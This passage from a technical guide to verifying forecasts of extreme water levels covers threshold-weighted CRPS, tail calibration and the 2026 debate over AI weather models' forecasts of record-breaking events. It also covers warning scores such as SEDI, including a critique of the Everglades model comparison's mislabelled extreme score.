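The first term is the average distance between the members and the observation. The second is half the average distance between pairs of members, which keeps the score from penalizing spread that reflects real uncertainty.

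Suppose the four members of an ensemble are 260, 280, 320 and 360 cm, and the river reaches 340 cm. The first term is 45 cm and the second is 21.25 cm, so the CRPS is 23.75 cm.

The threshold-weighted CRPS counts only the levels above the threshold:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}_t(F, y) = \int_{t}^{\infty} \left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\right)^2 dz$$

For an ensemble, this is the same as clipping the members and the observation at the threshold and computing the ordinary CRPS. With a threshold of 300 cm, the clipped members are 300, 300, 320 and 360 cm. The first term is now 30 cm and the second is 12.5 cm, which gives a score of 17.5 cm. If the river had reached only 250 cm, the score would have been 7.5 cm because two members forecast a flood. For low water, the integral runs from $-\infty$ up to the threshold, and the members and observation are clipped with min instead of max.

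For an ensemble with one member, the CRPS is the absolute error and the threshold-weighted CRPS is the clipped absolute error, so testers can compare point forecasts and ensembles on the same scale. To compare ensembles of different sizes, they should use the "fair" version, which replaces $2M^2$ with $2M(M-1)$ to correct for the penalty on small ensembles. In the example, this lowers the score from 17.5 to 13.3 cm.

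Lerch and colleagues gave each of their three forecasters a full distribution and repeated the simulation:

| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist again scores best if only the highest 5% of cases count. The threshold-weighted score ranks the perfect forecaster first, but only very slightly ahead of the unconditional forecaster. In further simulations, statistical tests based on weighted scores were generally no better at detecting the wrong forecast than tests based on ordinary scores. A weighted score emphasizes floods but can't make up for having few of them, so it is best to report the ordinary CRPS as well.

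The threshold can also be a time. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) uses ensemble forecasts of river height to predict when the river will first exceed the minor, moderate and major flood levels, and scores these times with a threshold-weighted CRPS that covers only the first 168 hours (seven days). The score is in hours, which is convenient for services that arrange evacuations.

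### Where an improvement comes from

Lower threshold-weighted scores are better, but a model's score almost always falls as the threshold rises, because fewer water levels count. A lower score at a higher threshold therefore does not mean that the model is better at severe floods. At each threshold, the tester should compare the model with a reference model, for example by computing the percentage by which its score is lower than the reference model's.

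A model can get a lower score than the reference without forecasting the floods any better. Suppose a test contains 1,000 forecasts and 20 floods. Model A's score averages 40 cm on the floods and 1 cm on the other 980 cases. Model B's also averages 40 cm on the floods, but 0.5 cm on the rest. Their overall scores are 1.78 and 1.29 cm, so B looks 28% better, but the whole gain comes from smaller false alarms. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' test on weather records, about 99% of one AI model's gain on heat came from cases where no record was broken.

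Fewer false alarms are a benefit, since people stop trusting a service that keeps warning of floods that never come. But an agency that wants to replace its model because it missed the last flood needs to know that B would probably have missed it too. Testers should therefore report how much of the total penalty comes from cases above the threshold and how much from the rest. They shouldn't rank models by the part above the threshold alone, because that would bring back the forecaster's dilemma.

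Threshold-weighted scores can also favour a model with muted extremes. Loveday and Hertneky compared two models' forecasts of six-hourly rainfall at American weather stations over 32 months. GraphCast, a fairly coarse AI model, forecast heavy rain much less often than it occurred, while the amounts from HRRR, a detailed physics-based model, closely matched the observed distribution. But GraphCast had the better threshold-weighted score at every lead time when each forecast came from the single grid point at the station, probably because HRRR incurred the double penalty for storms in slightly the wrong place. When they treated all the grid points in a surrounding area as an ensemble, HRRR did better at short lead times. A river model that gets the height of a flood right but its timing wrong can score worse than a flat forecast for the same reason.

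### Tail calibration

These scores can show that one model is better than another, but not that either model's probabilities for extreme levels are right. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, cite a proof that no proper score can reliably separate the true distribution from one with the wrong tail, and show that using several scores together does not help. The far tail contributes so little to the expected score that a badly wrong tail may barely change the score.

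One proposal is to check the tail directly, in two parts. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) give a simpler definition of tail calibration for a fixed threshold, which is easier to use in practice.

**Occurrence.** The water should exceed the threshold as often as the forecasts imply. The ratio for checking this is the observed number of exceedances divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceedance, $1 - F(t)$, over all cases. If the probabilities add up to 25 and there were 40 exceedances, the ratio is 1.6, so the forecasts understate the risk. Some studies, including that of Van Velthoven and colleagues, use the inverse ratio, so it helps to check which version a paper uses.

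**Severity.** When the water does exceed the threshold, it should rise as far above it as the forecasts imply. For each exceedance, compute

$$z = \frac{F(y) - F(t)}{1 - F(t)}$$

Suppose the forecast gave a 20% chance of exceeding 300 cm and a 5% chance of exceeding 340 cm, and the river reached 340 cm. Then $z$ is (0.95 − 0.80)/0.20, or 0.75, so three-quarters of the forecast's flood probability lay below the observed level. Over many floods, the values of $z$ should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If most are close to 1, the floods were worse than the forecasts implied. If an ensemble has no members above the threshold but a flood occurs, $z$ counts as 1.

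At low water, the occurrence check compares the number of levels below the threshold with the sum of $F(t)$. The severity check uses $1 - F(y)/F(t)$, so values close to 1 again mean that the event was worse than forecast.

A model can pass either check and fail the other. If it halves the probability of every level above the threshold, the severity values don't change, but floods are twice as common as forecast. Allen and colleagues construct a "misinformed" forecaster, whose forecasts reflect how much the risk varies from case to case but not which cases are risky. This forecaster predicts the right number of extremes overall. But when a severe one occurs, the forecast for that case has usually implied a much milder event.

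Even a model that passes both checks may be useless for warnings. A forecaster who issues the same long-term distribution of levels every day can be perfectly calibrated in the tail, but will never distinguish a dangerous week from a safe one. Errors can also cancel, for example if the probabilities are too high in spring and too low in autumn. Allen and colleagues suggest repeating the checks within groups of similar cases, which for a river could be seasons. This requires a lot of data, because seven floods at one gauge give only about seven independent values of $z$, too few to judge whether they are evenly spread. Testers will usually have to pool many gauges, each with its own threshold.

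Developers can train a model for better tail calibration, but this makes its forecasts of ordinary conditions less reliable. Wessel and colleagues tried three kinds of model on wind speeds in the UK, from simple statistical formulas to generative neural networks. None was calibrated in the upper tail, even the more flexible ones. Adding a threshold-weighted score or a penalty for poor tail calibration to the training target made forecasts of extreme winds more reliable but forecasts of ordinary winds less reliable.

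## The dispute over AI forecasts of record-breaking weather

Studies in 2026 disagreed on whether AI models can forecast record-breaking weather. In April, one team found that a physics-based model forecast record heat, cold and wind better than AI models did. In October, two other teams found that AI models did better on record heat. The teams had tested different kinds of forecast and checked them against different data. Anyone who tests water level models has to make the same choices, but a single gauge has too few record floods to show how much those choices matter, whereas global weather data contain thousands of record-breaking events.

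All three teams used ECMWF's models as the physics-based benchmark. ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, HRES, is a single model run, while its ensemble has 50. Most of the verification data also came from two ECMWF datasets. ERA5 reconstructs the weather of past decades with an older model version at a resolution of about 31 km. The HRES analysis is the estimate of current weather from which each HRES forecast starts, and it uses a newer model version at about 9 km. Both combine measurements with a weather model, so neither is a pure record of observations.

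### The first test

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, three AI models that issue point forecasts. They divided the world's land into grid cells about 28 km wide at the equator. For each cell and calendar month, the record was the most extreme value in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, roughly the period from which the AI models had learned. (The GraphCast version for 2020 had also learned from 2018 and 2019, so some of these "records" may not have been new to it.)

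ERA5 shows 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. Each record is for one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave can produce many of them.

Across all cases, GraphCast and FuXi had a lower RMSE than HRES for temperature at most lead times, and all three AI models did for wind. For record-breaking events alone, HRES had the lowest RMSE at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest at short lead times. The AI forecasts were too cool in record heat and too warm in record cold. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken, while HRES's errors grew much less.

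Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data. Physical equations have no such limit. Sebastian Engelke, a member of the team, said in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

### A single run against an average

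The October papers object that this test compared different kinds of forecast. The three AI models forecast something close to the conditional mean, which is the average over possible outcomes, whereas HRES forecasts one possible outcome. Scoring both only on days when a record was broken also creates the forecaster's dilemma, in which models that predict extremes too often can score better.

Averaging an ensemble's runs can by itself mute extremes considerably, as ECMWF's forecasts show. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) examined heat records in 2022. HRES was warmer than the mean of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80% of them and had a much lower RMSE on these records. Both forecasts come from physics-based models, so a lack of physics can't explain why the ensemble mean did worse.

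The growth of the errors is also weaker evidence for a cap than it seems, because even an ideal mean forecast falls short by an amount proportional to the observed anomaly. If the NSE is 0.95, each extra degree of observed heat adds about 0.05 degrees to the shortfall, compared with a full degree under a hard cap. How fast the errors grow is therefore better evidence for or against a cap than the fact that they grow.

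Zhang and colleagues knew about the forecaster's dilemma and ran two checks that are harder to dismiss. In the first, they selected cases where both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had smaller errors than GraphCast.

In the second check, the team counted how many of each model's forecast records occurred and how many of the observed records the model had forecast. They repeated the count after shifting all the forecasts up or down by various amounts, which partly corrects for underestimated peaks. HRES again did better.

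Biegert and colleagues reached the opposite result after a more thorough correction. They used EasyUQ to turn each model's point forecasts for 2020 into probabilities, then scored these with a threshold-weighted CRPS, using the monthly records as thresholds. GraphCast beat HRES at every lead time for records of temperature, wind, air pressure and rainfall. Its forecasts therefore contained useful information about records, even where the predicted values were too moderate.

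A forecasting service could not get the same benefit, because EasyUQ can only assign probability to values in the data used to fit it, and here those data included the new records. If a river service fitted EasyUQ to past floods, the forecast chance of a record flood would always be zero.

### Probabilistic forecasts of heat in 2022

Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles with ensembles. They tested two AI systems from Google, WeatherGen with 56 members and WeatherNext 2 with 64, against ECMWF's ensemble. They also included a version of ECMWF's ensemble statistically corrected for its usual errors, since weather services rarely issue raw model output.

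The main measure for records was the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the record is broken and 0 if it is not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it is not. The score is averaged over all cases, so both false alarms and misses raise it.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over ECMWF's raw ensemble, records at 72 hours | Share of observed records above every member, 12 to 120 hours | Observed records divided by forecast records, 72 hours |
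|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, raw | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

About four in ten records were higher than every member of ECMWF's raw ensemble, which means the ensemble gave them zero probability. The ensemble's members are too similar to each other at short lead times.

The corrected ensemble did as well as the AI systems on this measure, partly because it forecast too many records, about 39% more than occurred. The share of records above every member does not account for such false alarms. On the Brier score, which does, both AI systems beat the corrected ensemble, WeatherNext 2 by about 12% and WeatherGen by about 8%. These margins are smaller than those over the raw ensemble.

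For London's record heat on 19 July 2022, for example, every run of ECMWF's ensemble forecast too low a temperature for noon UTC at lead times of 36 and 12 hours. The AI systems, especially WeatherGen, gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one. In Brussels, however, the AI systems forecast too much heat until the lead time was shorter.

### Further beyond the record

A record can fall by a tenth of a degree or by five degrees, and a soft cap would matter most for the large margins. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore raised the threshold step by step beyond the old record. For heat, the threshold is

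$$u(k) = r + k\,s$$

where $r$ is the record for that place and month from 1979 to 2021, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the highest temperatures reached in that month in different years. If the July record is 38 °C and $s$ is 1.5 °C, the threshold at $k = 2$ is 41 °C. The scale makes margins comparable between places where temperatures vary a lot and places where they vary little.

They tested four AI ensembles (ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast) on land in 2022, using a coarser grid and ERA5 as the truth. At the old heat record, the four had a threshold-weighted CRPS 18–34% better than ECMWF's ensemble at two days and 2–10% better at ten days. At $k = 2$, their advantage at two days was 55–62%.

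This evidence against a cap is weaker than it looks, because only 28 cases in the whole year were that hot, compared with 5,129 at the old record itself. Each case is again one grid cell at one time, and some may belong to the same heatwave.

Most of the gain at $k = 2$ also came from cases without such extreme heat. ECMWF's ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so a model could improve on the ensemble's score just by raising fewer false alarms. In the 28 cases with such heat, three of the four AI systems had a larger penalty than the ensemble, and the fourth did only slightly better than it.

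The test itself may cause some of ECMWF's false alarms. The thresholds come from ERA5, while the ensemble uses a newer model with a slightly different climate. In a place where the yearly maxima hardly vary, a model that usually runs a little warmer than ERA5 will often forecast temperatures far above the ERA5 record.

Even at the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain in forecasting heat two days ahead came from cases where no record occurred. For the other three AI systems, the share was 54–58%, so they also did better on the records that occurred.

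The results for cold are better evidence that AI systems can forecast conditions far outside the local record. In two-day forecasts of the 203 cases at $k = 2$, all four AI systems had a smaller total penalty than ECMWF's ensemble. WeatherNext 2's average was 0.38 °C, and the ensemble's was 0.74 °C.

For wind forecasts made two days ahead, three AI systems were 16–19% better than ECMWF's ensemble at the old record, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. At ten days and $k = 2$, only ArchesWeatherGen was still better than the ensemble, while U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were about 5% worse.

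The two October papers define the occurrence ratio in opposite ways. Wessel and colleagues report a value of 1.48 for ECMWF's ensemble, which means that it forecast too few records. Under Van Velthoven and colleagues' definition, that value would be 0.68. Their own value for the ensemble, 8.3, means that it forecast far too many cases of extreme heat. Both results can be right because they concern different thresholds, grids and verification data.

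### Two versions of the truth

ERA5 and the HRES analysis often differ on whether a record was broken. Wessel and colleagues used the same thresholds for both and found 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis. Only 317,268 were in both, or 51% of the ERA5 records and 40% of the HRES records. Many of the others were close to each other in place and time. The HRES analysis had many more records along coasts and in mountains, where its finer grid matters most.

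Small differences are enough to cause this. Suppose the record is 38.0 °C, and one data set puts a hot day at 38.2 °C and the other at 37.9 °C. The 0.3 °C difference has little effect on the average error, but only the first data set shows a record. The same problem arises with water levels if a tester takes the flood threshold from one gauge and the observations from another whose datum differs by a few centimetres.

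The choice of data also affects which model wins. Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5, from which they had learned, and HRES against its own analysis. This is common practice, because each model tends to reproduce the biases of the data behind it. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, with records from 1979 to 2019, and switched the verification data. The table gives the RMSE for heat records at two days, in °C:

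| Model | Records and errors from ERA5 | Records from ERA5, errors from the HRES analysis | Records and errors from the HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.85 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.90 |

If each model is scored against its own data, as in the original study, HRES scores best, with 1.16 against 1.42 or more for the other models. HRES comes last by a wide margin if all the models are scored against ERA5, and first again if they are all scored against the HRES analysis. The first two columns cover the same forecasts of the same events and differ only in how the errors are measured.

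The reversal also appears across all cases, not only records. Against ERA5, the RMSE for temperature was 1.60 °C for HRES and about 1.0–1.1 °C for the AI models. Against HRES's own analysis, it was 0.96 °C for HRES and about 1.3–1.4 °C for the AI models. The same reversal appears in the cases where both GraphCast and HRES forecast a heat record. GraphCast had smaller errors against ERA5, and HRES had smaller errors against its own analysis.

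However, the verification data don't fully explain the first finding. Zhang and colleagues also scored operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the HRES analysis, and HRES still did better on records. GraphCast's developers had adapted its operational version to that analysis using data from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year, so this comparison should, if anything, have favored GraphCast.

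The AI ensembles' results also depend on the verification data. WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 clearly beat ECMWF's ensemble when Wessel and colleagues verified the forecasts against the HRES analysis, to which both systems were adapted. Against ERA5, ECMWF's ensemble had the better Brier score for records at 72 hours, and the AI systems did at 84 hours. In 2020, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat ECMWF's ensemble against ERA5 but was the worst model against the HRES analysis.

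Measurements from weather stations provide a more independent test, although both ERA5 and the HRES analysis use them. Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts at 5,778 stations, defining records by each station's own history. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was better than that of ECMWF's raw ensemble by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen's was better by 7% and 16%. The AI ensembles still missed about half of the station records, which were above every member's forecast, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's ensemble. The station results are the most convincing evidence for the AI systems on heat, because neither system learned directly from the station data.

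Tests of river forecasts usually already have such measurements from gauges. In tests of sea level forecasts, a model trained on satellite maps such as AVISO can have the same kind of advantage that GraphCast has on ERA5.

### What remains of the first finding

Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic AI models to have similar trouble with records, because those models are trained on the same historical data. In a conference talk on 7 May 2026, they limited their conclusion to models that issue point forecasts and said they were still evaluating probabilistic ones. In June they still suspected similar limits, according to *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026). By early December, they had apparently not published that evaluation or a reply to the October papers.

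A workshop paper by Biegert, Allen, Lerch and a Z. Zhang, probably the lead author of the April study, comes closest to an answer. Biegert and colleagues summarise it in their own article. The workshop paper compares HRES with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather and with a third AI model, Aurora, on records in 2022. All four models start from the same analysis, which is also the truth against which their forecasts are judged.

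HRES performs best when forecasts are evaluated only on observed records. When every model's forecasts are first turned into probabilities with EasyUQ, HRES is still best at short lead times, but not consistently at longer ones. On Taggart's score for mean forecasts, it is the worst of the four models at longer lead times. The AI models are penalized mostly for missed records, and HRES mostly for false alarms. The paper attributes the differences in ranking mainly to poor calibration, and much less to how well the models distinguish record days from other days.

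The finding that AI point forecasts are too moderate in record-breaking weather therefore holds up, and it matters to anyone who bases a warning directly on such a forecast. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' test for 2020, the three AI models forecast between 1,096 and 1,344 wind records two days ahead, while ERA5 contained 2,676 and the HRES analysis 5,096. FuXi forecast only 38 wind records ten days ahead.

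HRES's advantage in forecasting the strength of record winds is also more consistent than its advantage on heat. It had the smallest errors on observed wind records regardless of which data set defined the records or measured the errors. But when Van Velthoven and colleagues selected cases in which both HRES and an AI model forecast a wind record, the AI model had the smaller errors against ERA5, and the results against the HRES analysis were mixed. Part of HRES's advantage may therefore come from selecting cases by whether a record was observed.

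The results for heat and cold don't fit the broader claim that AI models cannot forecast beyond the record, but they don't prove that the models can extrapolate either. Record heat in London may resemble heat in Madrid that is already in a global model's training data, so experiments that withhold extremes from training test extrapolation more directly. The main ensemble comparisons in both October papers also cover only 2022, and ECMWF has since increased the resolution of its ensemble.

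Rain matters most for floods, but there is little evidence on how well AI models forecast it. Zhang and colleagues left it out because ERA5 rainfall has large regional errors, and neither October paper tested it. Biegert and colleagues did test it and found that GraphCast performed much better than HRES at short lead times, but they checked the forecasts against ERA5 rainfall.

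## Scoring warnings: hits, misses and false alarms

A flood warning is a yes-or-no forecast of whether the water level will cross a threshold. Residents use it to decide whether to move their cars. To test warnings, we count how often the forecast and observed levels both crossed the threshold, and how often only one did.

### The two-by-two table

Each case in the test belongs in one of four cells:

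| | Observed level extreme | Observed level not extreme |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast extreme** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Forecast not extreme** | Miss | Correct negative |

A case can be a single day or, if the tester has grouped the days into events, a whole flood. The example below uses days to match the Everglades study discussed later.

The service first has to turn a probabilistic forecast into a decision whether to warn. It picks a threshold probability, such as 30%, and warns whenever the forecast chance of flooding is higher. With a lower threshold, it catches more floods but also raises more false alarms. This choice is left implicit in a point forecast, such as the 260 cm in the storm example.

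Suppose a test covers 211 days, 42 of them extreme, and two models each catch 28 of the 42. Model C raises 5 false alarms and model D raises 60.

| Score | Formula | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | hits / (hits + misses) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| False alarm rate | false alarms / (false alarms + correct negatives) | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| False alarm ratio | false alarms / (false alarms + hits) | 0.15 | 0.68 |
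| Precision | hits / (hits + false alarms) | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Critical success index | hits / (hits + misses + false alarms) | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Frequency bias | (hits + false alarms) / (hits + misses) | 0.79 | 2.10 |

The hit rate, which some papers call recall or the probability of detection, can't tell the two models apart. All the other scores can.

The false alarm rate and the false alarm ratio are easy to confuse. The rate is the share of non-extreme days on which a model raises an alarm, and the ratio is the share of its alarms that are false. Model D has a false alarm rate of 36% and a false alarm ratio of 68%. Precision is 1 minus the false alarm ratio.

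A model can have a low false alarm rate but a high false alarm ratio when extremes are rare. If only 10 days in 1,000 were extreme and model C kept the same hit rate and its 3% false alarm rate, it would have about 7 hits and 29 false alarms, so about four out of five of its warnings would be false.

The critical success index leaves out the correct negatives, so a model gets no credit for the many days when no extreme level was forecast and none occurred. The meteorologist Hewson uses the index to define how far ahead a warning is worth having. His "deterministic limit" is the lead time at which hits equal misses plus false alarms, giving an index of 0.5. Model C is still within that limit and model D is well past it.

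### What happens when events are rare

The share of all forecasts that were right is a poor score for rare events. The statistician Stephenson illustrates this with Finley's 1880s tornado forecasts for the United States. Tornadoes occurred in 51 of the 2,803 cases. Finley had 28 hits, 23 misses and 72 false alarms, so 96.6% of his forecasts were right. Gilbert pointed out in 1884 that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time.

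Other scores also become hard to interpret, because most of them approach a trivial value as the event becomes rarer (Ferro, 2007, *Verification for deterministic forecasts of rare, binary events*). The following table shows this for an idealised model, with only the threshold changing. The model's forecasts have a correlation of 0.9 with the observed levels and the same normal distribution, so it forecasts extremes exactly as often as they occur.

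| Share of days that are extreme | Share of forecasts that are right | Hit rate and precision | False alarm rate | False alarm ratio | Critical success index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.8% | 0.69 | 0.035 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| 1% | 99.1% | 0.54 | 0.005 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.44 | 0.0006 | 0.56 | 0.28 |

Every row uses the same model. Its hit rate falls because most rare extremes are only slightly above the threshold, so a small error can turn a hit into a miss. The false alarm rate improves only because the model raises fewer alarms.

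A critical success index of 0.37 at one gauge isn't necessarily worse than 0.53 at another if floods are rarer at the first. These scores are suitable for comparing models on the same cases with the same threshold, but not for comparing gauges, periods or thresholds.

### SEDI

Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, proposed the symmetric extremal dependence index (SEDI) to deal with this problem. If $H$ is the hit rate and $F$ the false alarm rate,

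$$\mathrm{SEDI} = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{F\,(1-H)}{H\,(1-F)}\right)}{\ln\big(F\,H\,(1-F)\,(1-H)\big)}$$

A perfect forecast scores 1. Random warnings score 0 because their hit rate equals their false alarm rate. A negative score means the warnings are worse than chance.

For model C, $H$ is 28/42 and $F$ is 5/169. The quotient in the top line is 0.0152, and the product in the bottom line is 0.0064. Their logarithms are −4.18 and −5.05, so SEDI is 0.83. For model D, $F$ is 60/169 and SEDI drops to 0.43.

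The logarithms keep SEDI from falling towards zero as extremes become rarer. If a share $p$ of the days is extreme, and $H$ and $F$ shrink roughly like $p^a$ and $p^b$, their logarithms are roughly $a \ln p$ and $b \ln p$. As $p$ gets small, $1-F$ and $1-H$ approach 1, so their logarithms approach 0. The $\ln p$ then cancels, leaving $(b-a)/(b+a)$, which doesn't depend on how rare the event is. For the idealised model, SEDI is 0.83, 0.82 and 0.82 in the three rows of the table, while the critical success index falls by almost half.

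Ferro and Stephenson also describe the new index as harder to hedge than earlier ones, meaning that a forecaster has less to gain from issuing a dishonest forecast. Hedging is still possible, though, and a model with a good SEDI can behave oddly. A model that catches only 5 of the 42 extreme days and raises one false alarm has a SEDI of 0.42, almost the same as model D. But it warns on only 6 of the 211 days, while model D warns on 88, and most users would prefer one to the other.

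The formula also breaks down if any of the four cells is empty. With at least one hit and no false alarms, SEDI approaches 1, so a model that predicted only one flood in ten would look perfect. Empty cells are common in tests with few floods. When a cell is empty, the tester should report the counts instead.

The frequency bias helps to catch both problems. It compares how often a model produces events with how often they occur, which ECMWF treats as a basic check of quality. *PARDIG* (2026), which describes a system for estimating rain from satellite measurements, found that ERA5 and HRES produced too many cases of very light rain but far too few of heavy rain. Their frequency bias fell rapidly towards zero above 5 mm an hour. A river model that underestimates peaks would show the same pattern at its higher thresholds.

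### The Everglades study

The Everglades comparison of 17 models is one of the few to report a separate score for extreme water levels. Rangaraj and colleagues used daily records of 37 variables from October 2020 to August 2024, including 14 water levels and the flows through 19 gates and pumps. They trained the models on the first 989 days, tuned them on the next 211, and tested them on the last 211, from 29 January to 26 August 2024. The models forecast levels one, two, three and four weeks ahead at five stations (NP205, P33, G620, NESRS1 and NESRS2).

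For extremes, the team set a lower threshold at the 10th percentile and an upper one at the 90th, and reported a score that they call SEDI. These are the results at 28 days for six of the models, averaged over the stations:

| Model | MAE (ft) | Rank on MAE | Extreme score | Rank on extreme score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos | 0.088 | 1 | 0.710 | 1 |
| TSMixerx | 0.358 | 13 | 0.659 | 2 |
| Informer | 0.478 | 17 | 0.498 | 3 |
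| DLinear | 0.392 | 16 | 0.430 | 4 |
| NBEATS | 0.176 | 2 | 0.310 | 5 |
| NLinear | 0.185 | 3 | 0.140 | 12 |

Chronos leads on both measures. But the models ranked second to fourth on the extreme score are among the five worst of the 17 on MAE, and Informer, in third place, is the worst. The equation for the score suggests a simpler explanation than these models being good on extreme days and poor on ordinary ones, although that is possible in principle.

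### A hit rate under another name

In words, the equation is

$$\frac{\text{low days forecast as low} + \text{high days forecast as high}}{\text{all low days} + \text{all high days}}$$

This is a hit rate pooled over both tails. It omits the false alarm rate, which is needed to compute SEDI, so false alarms don't lower the score. Models C and D would both score 0.67.

A model that predicted 100 feet every day would be useless, but it would count as right on every high day and wrong on every low day, and would score about 0.5. That would put it level with Informer and ahead of 14 of the 17 models. In a strongly seasonal wetland, a model could score even higher by forecasting unrealistically low water throughout the dry season and unrealistically high water throughout the wet season. It would score 1 if all the extremes fell in the expected season.

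The paper doesn't give the number of extreme days behind each score, but it can be inferred to be roughly 42 at NP205 and NESRS2 and 41 at the other three stations. The scores match whole numbers of hits out of those totals. For example, Chronos's 0.786 at NP205 is 33/42, and its 0.659 at P33 is 27/41. The only exception is a model called TimeLLM, whose score of 0.001 at every station fits no such count. So many matches would be hard to explain otherwise.

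If it is right, the thresholds probably came from the test period. At each station, about 20% of the 211 days were extreme, which would be unlikely if the percentiles came from earlier years.

Informer scored 0.500, 0.488, 0.487, 0.512 and 0.500 at the five stations, or 20 or 21 days out of 41 or 42. A model would score about this if it caught every extreme day in one tail and none in the other, perhaps because its forecasts were always much too high or much too low. Informer's RMSE of 0.557 feet is not far above its MAE of 0.478 feet, which also fits a fairly steady error. The scores alone can't prove this, since a mixture of hits in both tails could give the same totals.

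Rangaraj and colleagues plotted TSMixerx's forecasts at P33, G620 and NESRS1, the three stations where it scored higher than Chronos. They noticed several false alarms between days 140 and 170 of the test, roughly mid-June to mid-July, and said these could lead to unnecessary warnings, although their score does not count false alarms.

At P33, TSMixerx caught 34 of 41 extreme days and Chronos caught 27. The paper doesn't report how many false alarms each model had there, but if TSMixerx had 30 and Chronos had 5, SEDI would be 0.80 for TSMixerx and 0.82 for Chronos, which would reverse their ranking. For simplicity, this calculation treats both tails as one kind of event.

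### Where the formula came from

For the formula, Rangaraj and colleagues cite *WEATHER-5K* (2024), a benchmark for forecasts at weather stations. *WEATHER-5K* gives the same pooled hit rate under the name SEDI, and cites two earlier weather papers for it instead of Ferro and Stephenson.

*ExtremeCast* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites Ferro and Stephenson but describes SEDI as the hit rate from classifying each point on the map as extreme or normal. Three members of the *ExtremeCast* team also worked on *WEATHER-5K*. The error may have started with this description, though its loose wording doesn't show which formula the team computed.

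*FuXi-Extreme* (2023), which *ExtremeCast* uses as a comparison, prints the correct formula. *YingLong-weather* (2024) prints a third version, which leaves out the factors $1-F$ and $1-H$. This version is a simpler index from the same family and does penalise false alarms. It gives model C a score of 0.79 and model D a score of 0.44.

Two papers that both report "SEDI" may therefore have measured different things. The quickest check is to look for the false alarm rate in the formula, since a score without it is not SEDI. This check will probably remain useful because researchers still use the *WEATHER-5K* data, for example in *Benchmarking Physics-Informed Time-Series Models for Operational Global Station Weather Forecasting*.

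### The follow-up

The mislabelled score also appears in the team's follow-up, first released in August 2025 and published at a data-mining conference a year later. Rangaraj and colleagues searched the historical record for periods that resembled the previous 100 days and gave these to Chronos as extra input. They chose the periods either by how similar their patterns were to the current one (Sim-RAF) or by how much statistical information they carried about it (MI-RAF).

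At 28 days, the extreme score was 0.488 for Chronos alone, 0.557 for Sim-RAF and 0.529 for MI-RAF. The team describes the gains as especially large during extreme events. The mean absolute error also fell, from 0.200 feet for Chronos alone to 0.186 feet for Sim-RAF and 0.173 feet for MI-RAF, so exaggerated forecasts probably don't explain the better hit rates.

However, the gains depend heavily on single stations. More than two-thirds of Sim-RAF's improvement came from G620, where the score rose from 0.525 to 0.775. That would fit 31 hits out of 40 extreme days instead of 21, and the ten extra days could all belong to one wet or dry spell. Most of MI-RAF's gain came from NESRS2, and MI-RAF did worse than Chronos alone at P33.

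Chronos's results at NESRS2 show that a model can have a small average error and still miss most extremes. Its 28-day MAE there was 0.141 feet, its lowest at any of the five stations, but it caught only 13% of the extreme days. In the first study it had caught 76% at the same station. The two tests cover different months of the same year, so neither figure is strong evidence of how the model will do next year.

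The scores of some rival models in the follow-up look wrong. TimeMixer's 28-day extreme scores are identical to those in the first study at all five stations, despite the new test period. TimeGPT and TimesFM have the same scores at 7 days as at 28 days at four of the five stations. DLinear's overall 28-day score is 0.394, although its station scores average 0.341. These scores affect any claim about how far Chronos is ahead of the other models, but not the comparison of Chronos with and without the extra input.

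### What the Everglades study still shows

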